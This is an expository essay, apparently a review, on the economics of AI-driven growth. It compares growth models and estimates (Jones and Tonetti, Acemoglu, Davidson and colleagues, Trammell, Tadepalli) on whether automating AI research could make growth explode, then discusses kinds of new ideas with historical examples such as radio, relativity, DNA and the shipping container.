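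Why does an explosion take so long? Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in one number, Φ (capital phi). If output rises by 1 percent and the extra money goes once round the loop, through research and better machines, output rises by another Φ percent. When Φ is above 1, each round is bigger than the last and growth explodes. But a round takes decades. In a simplified version of the model, the years until income becomes infinite, which really means until the model stops making sense, are

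1 / ((Φ − 1) · g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. With Φ at 1.40 and g at 1.4 percent, that is about 178 years.

The March revision sets σ at 0.3, which lowers Φ to 0.95, so growth in the baseline no longer explodes. It rises slowly toward a limit of 19 percent a year and reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Whether baseline growth explodes therefore depends on σ, which the authors changed within three months. The slow start is the more robust result because it appears in both versions.

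Even so, automation may not explain all of the early acceleration. To match past growth, the March model needs a drag of 0.6 percent a year from unexplained causes, which Jones and Tonetti assume slowly fades. The fading drag could account for much of the half-point rise in growth by 2075, even if AI had no unusual effect.

#### Would AI change the model itself?

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the paper as a history of automation but doubts it as a forecast. He points out that a single stock of ideas improves every task in the model, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, because that is where the profit is. But firms have always had reason to automate their most expensive tasks, and the measured rate of 1.7 percent a year already includes the results. The objection is strong only if AI makes research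 easier to direct at bottlenecks than it used to be.

Coey's complaint that the model has no separate category for ideas about AI is harder to answer. In the simulation, a better AI system speeds up research only after it has raised the output of the whole economy, which increases the research budget. But an AI company can use a better AI programming system on its next project within days. Other economists have built models in which AI research has its own feedback loop.

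He also doubts that the numbers in the idea production function will stay constant, since AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ. Moving φ from −2 to −1 would raise Φ in the March revision from 0.95 to about 1.43. That is enough to make growth explode, though by the simplified formula the explosion would still take nearly 120 years.

In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti tested a milder change, a one-off boost of 25 percent to research on top of the automation already in the model. Output after 20 years was then 22 percent above trend instead of 4 percent, and growth reached 7.3 percent by 2100 instead of 4.3 percent. A boost of that size is plausible, because it is smaller than the 1.44-fold gain that Benjamin Jones calculates for AI that perfects half of the tasks machines already do in research, although some of that gain may already be in the simulation.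 The estimate of 4 percent by 2040 therefore applies to AI that continues the historical pattern, and AI that is even modestly better for research than earlier machines were would raise output considerably more.

### If the whole economy improved like computers

The same model can produce much faster growth. In a variant called "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, about 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In the May version, which Charles Jones presented at Stanford in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth starts at 4.7 percent and rises to 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. Income is 3.2 times the old trend in 2040 and 23.5 times in 2050. In the March revision, growth is nearly 10 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must keep some essential tasks.

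The simulation starts in 2020, but the real economy did not jump to 4.7 percent growth that year. The result is better read as 13 percent growth about 20 years after machines everywhere begin to improve at the pace the simulation assumes. If they began now, that would be the mid-2040s.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks even this is too slow. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), he expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He accepts the model but disputes when people will stop being the bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of task. McCluskey expects robots that do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and thinks this difference explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth.

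The point about the data is right, and refining the historical accounting can't fix the problem. The forecast about robots has less support. McCluskey relies mainly on AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, says this will carry over to physical ones, and cites research on more dexterous robots. Charles Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car. Self-driving vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. Even with perfect robots, growth would face other limits. The blog mentions energy, and Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that AI can't create more land or natural resources.

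Some economists who are very optimistic about the technology still expect slower growth than in the fast variant. Moll and Imas (2026) write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. Charles Jones himself has helped to model a much faster case. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The scenarios illustrate what would follow from different speeds of automation, and their range shows how little economists can say about growth until they know that speed.

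### If AI only keeps growth at 2 percent

None of the simulations includes the possibility that AI, like earlier major technologies, merely keeps growth at 2 percent. Charles Jones calls this "business as usual" and describes it as pessimistic but possible. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, so a slow start would be weak evidence about AI's eventual importance.

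Steady growth of 2 percent a year would make people 16 times as rich in 2160 as in 2020. For the first decades, it also yields higher incomes than the January simulation, which starts from growth of only 1.4 percent. By 2060, income is about 2.1 times its 2020 level in that simulation, including the gain from AI, compared with 2.2 times under steady 2 percent growth. The March revision avoids this by starting from 2 percent, but its growth rate in 2075 is only half a percentage point higher than business as usual.

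Charles Jones leans toward the larger effect and expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In the essay that accompanies his talks, he also argues that bottlenecks may delay the benefits of AI but make its dangers arrive sooner. An economy needs nearly all of its essential tasks to improve before it gets much richer, but someone who uses AI to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory has to damage only one of them to cause harm. He thinks the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion a year on AI safety, about a third of a percent of its output.

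### Acemoglu's low estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, expects AI to add little to output over ten years. His figure is far below the "Moore's Law Everywhere" variant but close to the January simulation, in which output is roughly 1 percent above trend after the first ten years. His estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), whose abstract appears on The Living Library. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule which holds that when an activity gets cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the saving multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. Inc. Russia gives the first two steps as Acemoglu explained them in a recent essay:

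1. By the end of the 2020s, AI will be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20 percent of work in the US economy.
2. Judging by how electricity and computers spread, firms will automate only a quarter of that within ten years, or about 5 percent of all work.
3. Multiplying this by the average cost saving gives a rise in total factor productivity of at most 0.66 percent over the whole decade. The implied saving is roughly 13 percent per task.
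4. More productive firms also invest more, so output rises by somewhat more than productivity, by 1.1 to 1.6 percent according to Infobae's *Daron Acemoglu, economista turco y premio nobel, sobre la productividad* (2026).

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence on savings comes from tasks whose answers are easy to check. He expects smaller savings where the work depends on context and judgment. Lichtenberg (2026) reported Acemoglu's productivity estimate as 0.55 percent.

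He stood by the forecast in October 2026 but called it "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *'AI won't take your job anytime soon'*. He concedes that the models have improved faster than he expected. Earlier in the year he told the Washington Post, in remarks quoted by MIT News, that progress had accelerated around the end of 2025. But he says applications that firms can easily adopt are still missing. He notes that power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. He also cites his own experience with dictation, which he has relied on since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. The software is advertised as 99 percent accurate, but he has to reread every email because the remaining 1 percent can change the meaning of a sentence.

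The formula is uncontroversial, but economists disagree about its inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's work with a 2024 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula but put the gain at about 0.7 percentage points a *year*, against less than 0.1 for Acemoglu. If firms automated all of the exposed 20 percent within the decade and saved half the cost, the formula would give 10 percent instead of 0.66. History supports Acemoglu's caution about adoption. His figure of 20 percent is more doubtful now, because he based it on what he expected AI to be able to do in the 2020s, and he admits that AI has moved faster.

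Acemoglu's estimate includes savings on tasks that people already do, but no discoveries made by AI. Over the next hundred years, that omission matters more than the estimate's inputs. The savings raise income once, so a country that is 1.5 percent richer after ten years because of them is still 1.5 percent richer after a hundred. But if AI's contribution to research added just a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, people a century from now would be about 10 percent richer.

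## Whether AI that improves AI could make growth explode

AI that helps build better AI creates a feedback loop, in which research improves the tools for the next round of research. This could lead to explosive growth, which economists define as growth whose rate keeps rising. At a steady 2 percent a year, income doubles every 35 years, but in explosive growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. Some economists instead use a numerical threshold, such as growth in world output of at least 30 percent a year, which Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) use in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*.

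If each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and the modeled quantity becomes infinite on a particular date. Economists call this a singularity, although nothing becomes infinite in reality.

### The threshold

In the idea production function from the first section, technology grows at the rate g = c · S^λ · A^(φ−1), where S is research effort and A is the stock of ideas. Now suppose that AI does the research instead of people, and that the number of AI researchers is proportional to A. That could happen in two ways. If A stands for the quality of AI software, a program that needs half as much computing power lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If A stands for technology in general, better technology raises output, which pays for more chips. Either way, A replaces S in the equation:

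g = c · A^(λ+φ−1)

If the exponent is positive, every advance makes the next one come faster, and growth explodes. If it is negative, growth slows down. The threshold is easier to use as a ratio:

r = λ/(1−φ), and growth explodes if r is above 1

r is the number of times technology eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. Economists estimate it by dividing the past growth of a technology by the past growth of the research effort behind it.

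The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. In both, software quality takes 12 months to double the first time, the number of chips stays fixed, and λ is 1.

| | φ = 0.5 (r = 2) | φ = −0.5 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |
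| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 3.3 years | 75 years |

In both columns, the number of AI researchers doubles each time quality doubles. In the left column, each doubling also makes further percentage gains 1.4 times as hard, so progress still speeds up and the singularity comes after 41 months. In the right column, each doubling makes them 2.8 times as hard, which outweighs the extra researchers, so progress slows.

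Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) collected estimates of r. For the whole US economy, r is about 1/3, far below the threshold. At that value, automating research alone would raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Ekerdt and Wu found that falling researcher ability explains part of the past decline in research productivity. If so, r rises to about 3/5, because a company can copy its best AI researcher without any loss of ability. For computer chips, r is about 5. For AI software, it appears to be slightly above 1. The computing power needed for a given result has roughly halved each year, according to a 2025 review by Eth and Davidson that Trammell and Korinek cite, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than this efficiency.

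Even below the threshold, AI could cause a large temporary burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is about the number of human researchers worldwide today, and the stock of chips has been doubling roughly every ten months.

### Combining software, chips and the economy

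The estimates above treat each field separately, but better chips also help software researchers, and a richer economy can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links as two feedback loops: a technological loop, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

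A simplified version with three fields shows how the loops add up. Let f be the share of a field's research tasks that AI does, and suppose the AI research workforce grows by 1 percent.

- Software research grows by f percent, so software eventually improves by f·r percent, using the values for software.
- Hardware improves by f·r percent, using the values for hardware.
- General technology also improves by f·r percent, using its own values. With the extra machines that higher output pays for, output rises by f·r/(1−α) percent, where α is capital's share of income.

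Better software, better chips and more chips all enlarge the AI workforce. If the three effects add up to more than the original 1 percent, the next round is bigger than the last:

f·r (software) + f·r (hardware) + f·r/(1−α) (general technology) > 1

Suppose r for software is 0.8. Fully automating software research then contributes 0.8, which is too little to sustain the loop on its own. If AI also does 5 percent of research tasks in the other two fields, hardware adds 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, and general technology adds 0.025, with r and α both at 1/3. The total is 1.075, just enough for an explosion. These values are illustrative, but they show why automating a little chip research could matter so much.

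In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, full automation of software research plus 5 percent automation elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. That result depends on several assumptions:

- AI already does all software research when the six years begin. The simulation doesn't predict when that will happen.
- The recent trends in AI progress used to set the model's values remain a good guide when AI is far better than today's.
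- Tasks left to people don't hold research back too much. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks leave the result standing if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.
- Research can usefully absorb a rapidly growing number of AI researchers.
- Physical limits don't stop progress first.

The starting growth rate explains most of the difference from Jones and Tonetti's simulation, where an explosion takes more than a century. In the left column of the table, software improves so fast at the start that the singularity comes in under three and a half years. With the same φ but a starting growth rate of 1.4 percent a year, it would take 143 years.

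### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years even without a software feedback loop. The cost of running AI of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, these trends would let the number of AIs doing research grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by at most 4 percent.

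MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI research effort would grow 600 times as fast as human research effort, since 2,400 percent a year is 600 times 4 percent. The ratio is smaller when comparing doubling times, at about 80, because AI research effort would double every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years.

They then calculate how much research effort it would take to make a century of technological progress in a decade, using the idea production function with λ at 0.75 and φ at −1.4. At those values, today's 4 percent growth in research effort produces 1.25 percent growth in technology.

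1. Some researchers duplicate each other's work, so making progress ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much effort.
2. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast. To keep up, research effort has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade.
3. In total, effort must rise about 620-fold.

Their conservative scenario begins once AI contributes as much research effort as people do. They assume that training runs stop growing, that there is no software feedback loop, and that AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. Over ten years that is a ten-million-fold increase, which they calculate would yield about 300 years of progress.

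The apparently large margin depends on λ staying at 0.75 while research effort grows ten-million-fold, but the evidence for that value comes from a period when effort grew only about 20-fold. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less favourable equation, in which every tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate. Annual technology growth then rises from 1.5 percent to 19.6 percent over the decade, and they concede that the case is no longer clear. Before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, growth averages about 10.6 percent a year if AI research effort builds up steadily, which amounts to some 70 years of progress at the old rate.

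They also address the objection that research needs experiments as well as thought. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most informative experiments, replace some experiments with simulations, and reuse old data. They add that slow fields need not hold back overall progress, because rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in medicine.

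That last reply works for a count of discoveries but is much weaker for incomes or health. A century of progress in mathematics would not cure a patient, and if fields are bottlenecks for one another, as in Benjamin Jones's model, the slow ones matter most. A century of progress in a decade is therefore easier to believe for knowledge than for living standards.

### Whether millions of researchers can work at once

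A larger research workforce helps only if its members can do different useful things at the same time. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks growth models have neglected this limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory. Today's engineers couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many joined the team, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually in several rounds.

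AI research has the same problem. Many of the calculations in training a model have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips can run more experiments at once without making each one faster. A million AI researchers would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

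He therefore adds a ceiling on the amount of research effort that people or machines can use at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling. What happens depends on how fast it rises:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the explosion happens as in the standard model.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology, growth still explodes, but later.
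- If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In this model, an r above 1 is necessary for a software explosion but no longer sufficient. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. New AI researchers can start with everything their predecessors knew and share code and experimental records, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. His objection weakens a precise forecast, such as six years, more than it weakens the case that an explosion is possible.

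### Chips for experiments

AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace this computing power with more thinking. In their main model, the two are good substitutes, so more thinking can make up for scarce chips. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, the elasticity of substitution fell to about zero, which would mean that additional thinking is almost useless without additional chips.

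The estimates support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data on wages and computing power are limited. The disagreement is partly about whether a method that works on a small model also works on a large one. If it usually does, AI researchers can learn a great deal from small experiments, but if they have to test every important idea at full size, a fixed stock of chips will limit their progress no matter how many researchers there are.

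The economic loop can relieve a shortage of chips, because higher output can pay for more of them. But this feedback is limited by how quickly chip factories and power stations can be built, so even if growth eventually explodes, it won't do so as quickly as software can improve.

### Physical limits and the rest of the economy

No explosion can continue forever, but the known physical limits seem too distant to prevent one from starting. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does. Their learning efficiency would have to double about 17 times to close that gap, and the brain is probably not the most efficient design possible.

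The whole economy also has room to grow. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth. If machines could do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, capital and the remaining human labour would together earn about 95 percent of income. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, output would then grow by 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when capital earns a third of income. Growth could accelerate for a long time before scarcer resources eventually slowed it.

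Automating production as well as research would make an explosion much easier to reach, because the condition becomes r/(1−α) > 1, where α is capital's share of income. With r = 1/3, the estimate for the whole economy, this ratio is only 0.5 if capital earns a third of income, but it exceeds 1 if capital earns more than two-thirds. The low economy-wide estimate of r is therefore a good reason to doubt that automated research alone would cause an explosion, but it gives little reason to doubt one if AI and robots can do nearly all work.

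A software explosion would not necessarily make incomes explode. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the narrow abilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from the broad abilities useful elsewhere. The narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones do not. Past growth is also a reason for caution. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes only about 20 percent of the growth in US output per hour since 1988 to research spending, and about half to additional capital.

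That accounting understates the role of ideas, because new ideas are a large part of why additional capital is profitable. But Epoch AI also attributes only half of the growth in total factor productivity to research, and the rest to sources such as better management and learning on the job. Automated research would speed those up only indirectly.

### Does an explosion need unlikely numbers?

Almeida and colleagues concluded in January 2024 that a growth explosion was not imminent because it would need a very particular and perhaps unlikely combination of parameter values. They tested three models. In the one most similar to those above, AI makes researchers in other fields more productive, and general knowledge makes AI researchers more productive. The strength of this loop is the return r for general knowledge times the return r for AI.

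Almeida and colleagues set λ at 0.8 in both fields. They set 1−φ, the rising difficulty of ideas, at 3.1 in general research and 0.4 in AI, borrowing the AI value from estimates for computer chips. Dividing λ by 1−φ gives returns of 0.26 and 2, and their product is 0.52, well below 1. With the number of researchers growing by 1 percent a year, growth settles at 1.6 percent a year in general knowledge and 5.2 percent in AI. Growth exploded only when they assumed that progress in AI gets easier, in percentage terms, as discoveries accumulate.

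The "unlikely" result is sensitive to the assumed difficulty. Trammell and Korinek report an r of 5 for chips, which implies a difficulty of 0.2 if λ is 1. Using 0.2 instead of 0.4 doubles the return in AI to 4 and raises the product to 1.03, just above the threshold. However, chips may be a poor proxy for AI software, whose returns seem to be much lower.

The more important difference is that human researchers remain essential in this model. Almeida and colleagues set aside AI that could replace researchers, which they described as science fiction. They give a good reason to expect that growth won't explode if AI only assists people, but their calculations don't cover the case Davidson and colleagues simulate.

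### The measurement that would help most

Much of the disagreement about a software explosion is about r for AI software when the number of chips is fixed, that is, whether doubling research effort at least doubles the software's efficiency. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip delivers on tasks that AI already does, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, research still has to wait for the tasks that people do. If AI takes on more of those tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips are spread across more work.

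Tadepalli measured capability by the length of tasks that AI completes successfully half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months. Capability and efficiency each have their own r, and both must exceed 1 for growth to explode. His central estimate of r is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent range for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. Growth exploded in 49 percent of his simulations. It exploded in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

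The most useful measurement is therefore how fast the computing power needed for a fixed set of AI research tasks is falling, compared with how fast research effort is growing. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. AI companies could narrow this range, and Cunningham and colleagues list efficiency growth inside the companies among the figures they could feasibly publish. The policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the current evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and makes access to information about automated AI research its first priority for governments.

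Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how strong the whole loop is now. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each additional point has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, though this figure has been rising. Tadepalli's near-even odds are compatible with this result because they concern where the loop leads as automation continues, not whether it already sustains itself. However, his model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so his estimate of 49 percent may be too high.

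Even a good measurement of efficiency wouldn't show how many AI agents can usefully do research at once. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. At some size, extra agents will mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then improve the tools that coordinate the agents and see how far that limit rises. If it barely rises, forecasts of an explosion within a few years are too early, even if r for software is well above 1.

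## What counts as a new idea

Growth models put every idea into one stock, A, so a theory of gravity and a better packing crate count equally if they raise productivity by the same amount. Debates about AI usually need a finer distinction. Many people suspect the biggest advances require "genuinely new" ideas, but that phrase has at least five meanings, and an AI system that can produce one kind may not be able to produce another.

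| Kind of new idea | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New result | A true statement or working design that nobody has produced before | The product of two 50-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied |
| Recombination | Existing ideas that someone joins for the first time | William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump |
| Find in a known space | A good candidate among possibilities that existing rules already define | One useful drug among about 10^60 possible molecules |
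| New question | A problem that existing concepts can express but nobody had posed | Why is the night sky dark, if stars fill an endless universe? |
| New concept or framework | A change in the rules, which allows ideas that the old rules excluded or could not express | Curved space as the cause of gravity |

These kinds overlap, and nearly every new idea involves a new result, so a new result is the weakest standard. According to RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), producing a new finding isn't very hard, since logically linking a few well-known facts can yield one, but finding one that matters is hard.

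Asking a new question also takes a different skill from answering one. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was a top student who could predict the questions in his exams. He was then shocked to find himself an average researcher, because he struggled to question what he had learned.

### Boden's creativity and Kuhn's revolutions

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, defined creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are both new and valuable, and divided it into three kinds:

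- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. It includes analogies, such as the picture of the atom as a tiny solar system.
- **Exploratory creativity** searches a "conceptual space", meaning everything that the rules of some style or theory allow. The rules stay the same, but the explorer may reach places nobody has visited.
- **Transformational creativity** changes or drops one of the rules. Chemists once assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, so benzene could not be a ring. August Kekulé gave up that assumption and opened a large new field of chemistry.

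In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden describes the deepest cases of creativity as those in which people think something they could not have thought before. But she admits that exploration and transformation have no clear boundary, since even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before. Someone has to judge whether the change is fundamental. She also thinks the vast majority of what professional scientists and artists do is exploration.

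Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Only ideas that are new in history add to the stock A. But an idea that is new only to its inventor is enough to test whether a person or machine can invent, so independently rediscovering an old theory would be good evidence of that ability.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn drew a related distinction between normal science and scientific revolutions. Scientists mostly do normal science, in which they share a paradigm, a body of theories, methods and model solutions from which they learn which puzzles are worth solving and what a solution looks like. They also find anomalies, which are results the paradigm cannot explain. If enough serious anomalies build up, the field may enter a crisis, and a revolution occurs when its members move to a new paradigm.

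A new concept can be transformational without causing a revolution, as Kekulé's ring was, because Boden's categories describe changes in ideas and Kuhn's describe changes in a scientific community. Revolutions also need normal science to become useful. According to an essay published by O'Reilly, thousands of people had to fill in the missing pieces of quantum mechanics and test the theory after its founders.

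### More combinations than anyone can test

In *Recombinant Growth*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (1998) modeled economic growth as the result of combining existing ideas to make new ones. He compared inventors to plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to get new ones. In one of his examples, retold in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), Thomas Edison got the idea of a home lighting network by combining the light bulb with the existing system of gas pipes. Each successful combination becomes another idea that inventors can combine with the rest.

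A stock of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500, so ten times as many ideas give about 100 times as many pairs. Suppose inventors start with 100 ideas and one pair in 100 is useful. The table compares inventors who can test every new pair within a year with those who can test only 5,000 pairs a year.

| Years | Ideas, if inventors test every pair | Ideas, if they test 5,000 pairs a year |
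|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 212 | 200 |
| 3 | 324 | 250 |
| 4 | 624 | 300 |
| 5 | 2,044 | 350 |
| 6 | 20,980 | 400 |
| 7 | 2.2 million | 450 |

With limited testing, about 66,000 pairs remain untried after seven years, and more new pairs appear each year than anyone can examine. In Weitzman's model, turning a possible combination into a usable one costs money, and research gets a fixed share of output. If output rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, so does the number of tests. In this example, 50 tests a year for each existing idea would eventually make the stock grow by 50 percent a year, which is fast but steady. Because possible new ideas are abundant, *Recombinant Growth* identifies the capacity to process them as the ultimate limit to growth.

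*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2021) gives another reason why a rapid increase in possible combinations need not make growth explode. Ten ingredients make about 1,000 possible recipes, and 20 make about a million. But excellent recipes are rare. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, in which each equal step up in quality is rarer by the same factor, the best of a million recipes is only about twice as good as the best of a thousand. Doubling the number of ingredients then roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe, even if testing is free.

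AI can therefore relax this limit by predicting which combinations will work or testing them cheaply, rather than by proposing more of them, since they are already plentiful. In 2009, Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest kind for computers because they could combine concepts endlessly but lacked the broad knowledge needed to pick out the interesting results. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge from text.

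Companies also have to want to pursue the bolder combinations. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, combining distant ideas fails more often than combining closely related ones but leads to larger advances. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms at first aim for more distant combinations. Under certain conditions, they return to closer ones once automation passes a certain level, because rivals also innovate faster and a breakthrough stays profitable for less time. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason not to assume that AI capable of radical ideas would mostly be used to pursue them.

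### Radio, relativity, DNA and the shipping container

James Clerk Maxwell's equations of the 1860s gave physics a new framework. Michael Faraday had proposed that electric and magnetic forces act through fields that fill space. Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, traces this idea partly to Faraday's religious belief in the unity of nature. Maxwell put the fields into mathematical form and found that waves in them should travel at the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in the late 1880s. In the 1890s Guglielmo Marconi combined equipment like Hertz's with aerials, better detectors and telegraph keys to send messages. Radio was a recombination, but one of its ingredients came from a new framework. Radio greatly changed the economy, though regular broadcasting began only around 1920, more than half a century after Maxwell's equations.

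Special relativity is harder to classify, because its best-known equations already existed and most of Einstein's achievement was a new explanation of them. Physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, but in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. In 1905 Einstein derived Lorentz's equations from two general principles, made the ether unnecessary, and changed what physicists meant by space and time.

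General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, doesn't fit Kuhn's pattern well, because no crisis came before it. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports an argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind that Newton's theory had passed extremely precise tests. Mercury's orbit differed slightly from the theory's predictions, but astronomers had explained this by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan.

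Relativity has had a modest direct economic effect. It makes clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day, which the system has to correct, but engineers could have measured and removed the drift without knowing its cause. Nuclear power depended more on the experiments that revealed fission in 1938 than on Einstein's formula for the energy in matter.

James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA in 1953 by searching a known space of possible structures. They built models from chemical parts whose shapes were largely known, and used Rosalind Franklin's X-ray evidence and Erwin Chargaff's measurements to narrow the choice. Linus Pauling searched the same space and published a wrong structure with three strands. The correct structure gave biology a new framework, because its two matching strands suggested how genes copy themselves. Large economic returns came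 only after biologists developed ways to cut and join DNA in the 1970s. US regulators approved the first drug made with these methods, human insulin, in 1982.

The shipping container needed no new science. Railways had carried goods in large boxes for decades when the American trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean put 58 of them on a converted tanker in 1956. Loading loose cargo on a ship cost $5.83 a ton that year, and loading McLean's boxes cost about 16 cents a ton. The full benefits took much longer to arrive, because ports had to rebuild their docks and companies had to agree on standard sizes. Cheap and reliable shipping then let manufacturers spread production across continents.

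How deeply an idea changes people's concepts is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the economy. The shipping container has probably done more for incomes than relativity has. These four famous successes are too few to establish how often each kind of idea matters, but they refute the claim that only new frameworks can transform an economy. An economy may grow for decades by recombining what people already know, but over a century it may need new frameworks to supply new knowledge to recombine. Nobody could have made radio, for example, by recombining what people knew in 1850.

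### Could a machine rediscover relativity?

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported in February 2026 that Demis Hassabis had proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A test of inventive ability requires only that the idea be new to the system, as general relativity would be.

With a 1911 cutoff, the training text would include the assumptions from which Einstein built general relativity, because he had already published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Zahavy doubts that language models can invent such assumptions, but even he thinks a model could probably derive general relativity from them. A 1904 cutoff would test whether a model can invent the assumptions as well as derive the theory. For special relativity,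 the judges would also have to look beyond the equations, because Lorentz's theory would pass a test that accepted any formally equivalent answer.

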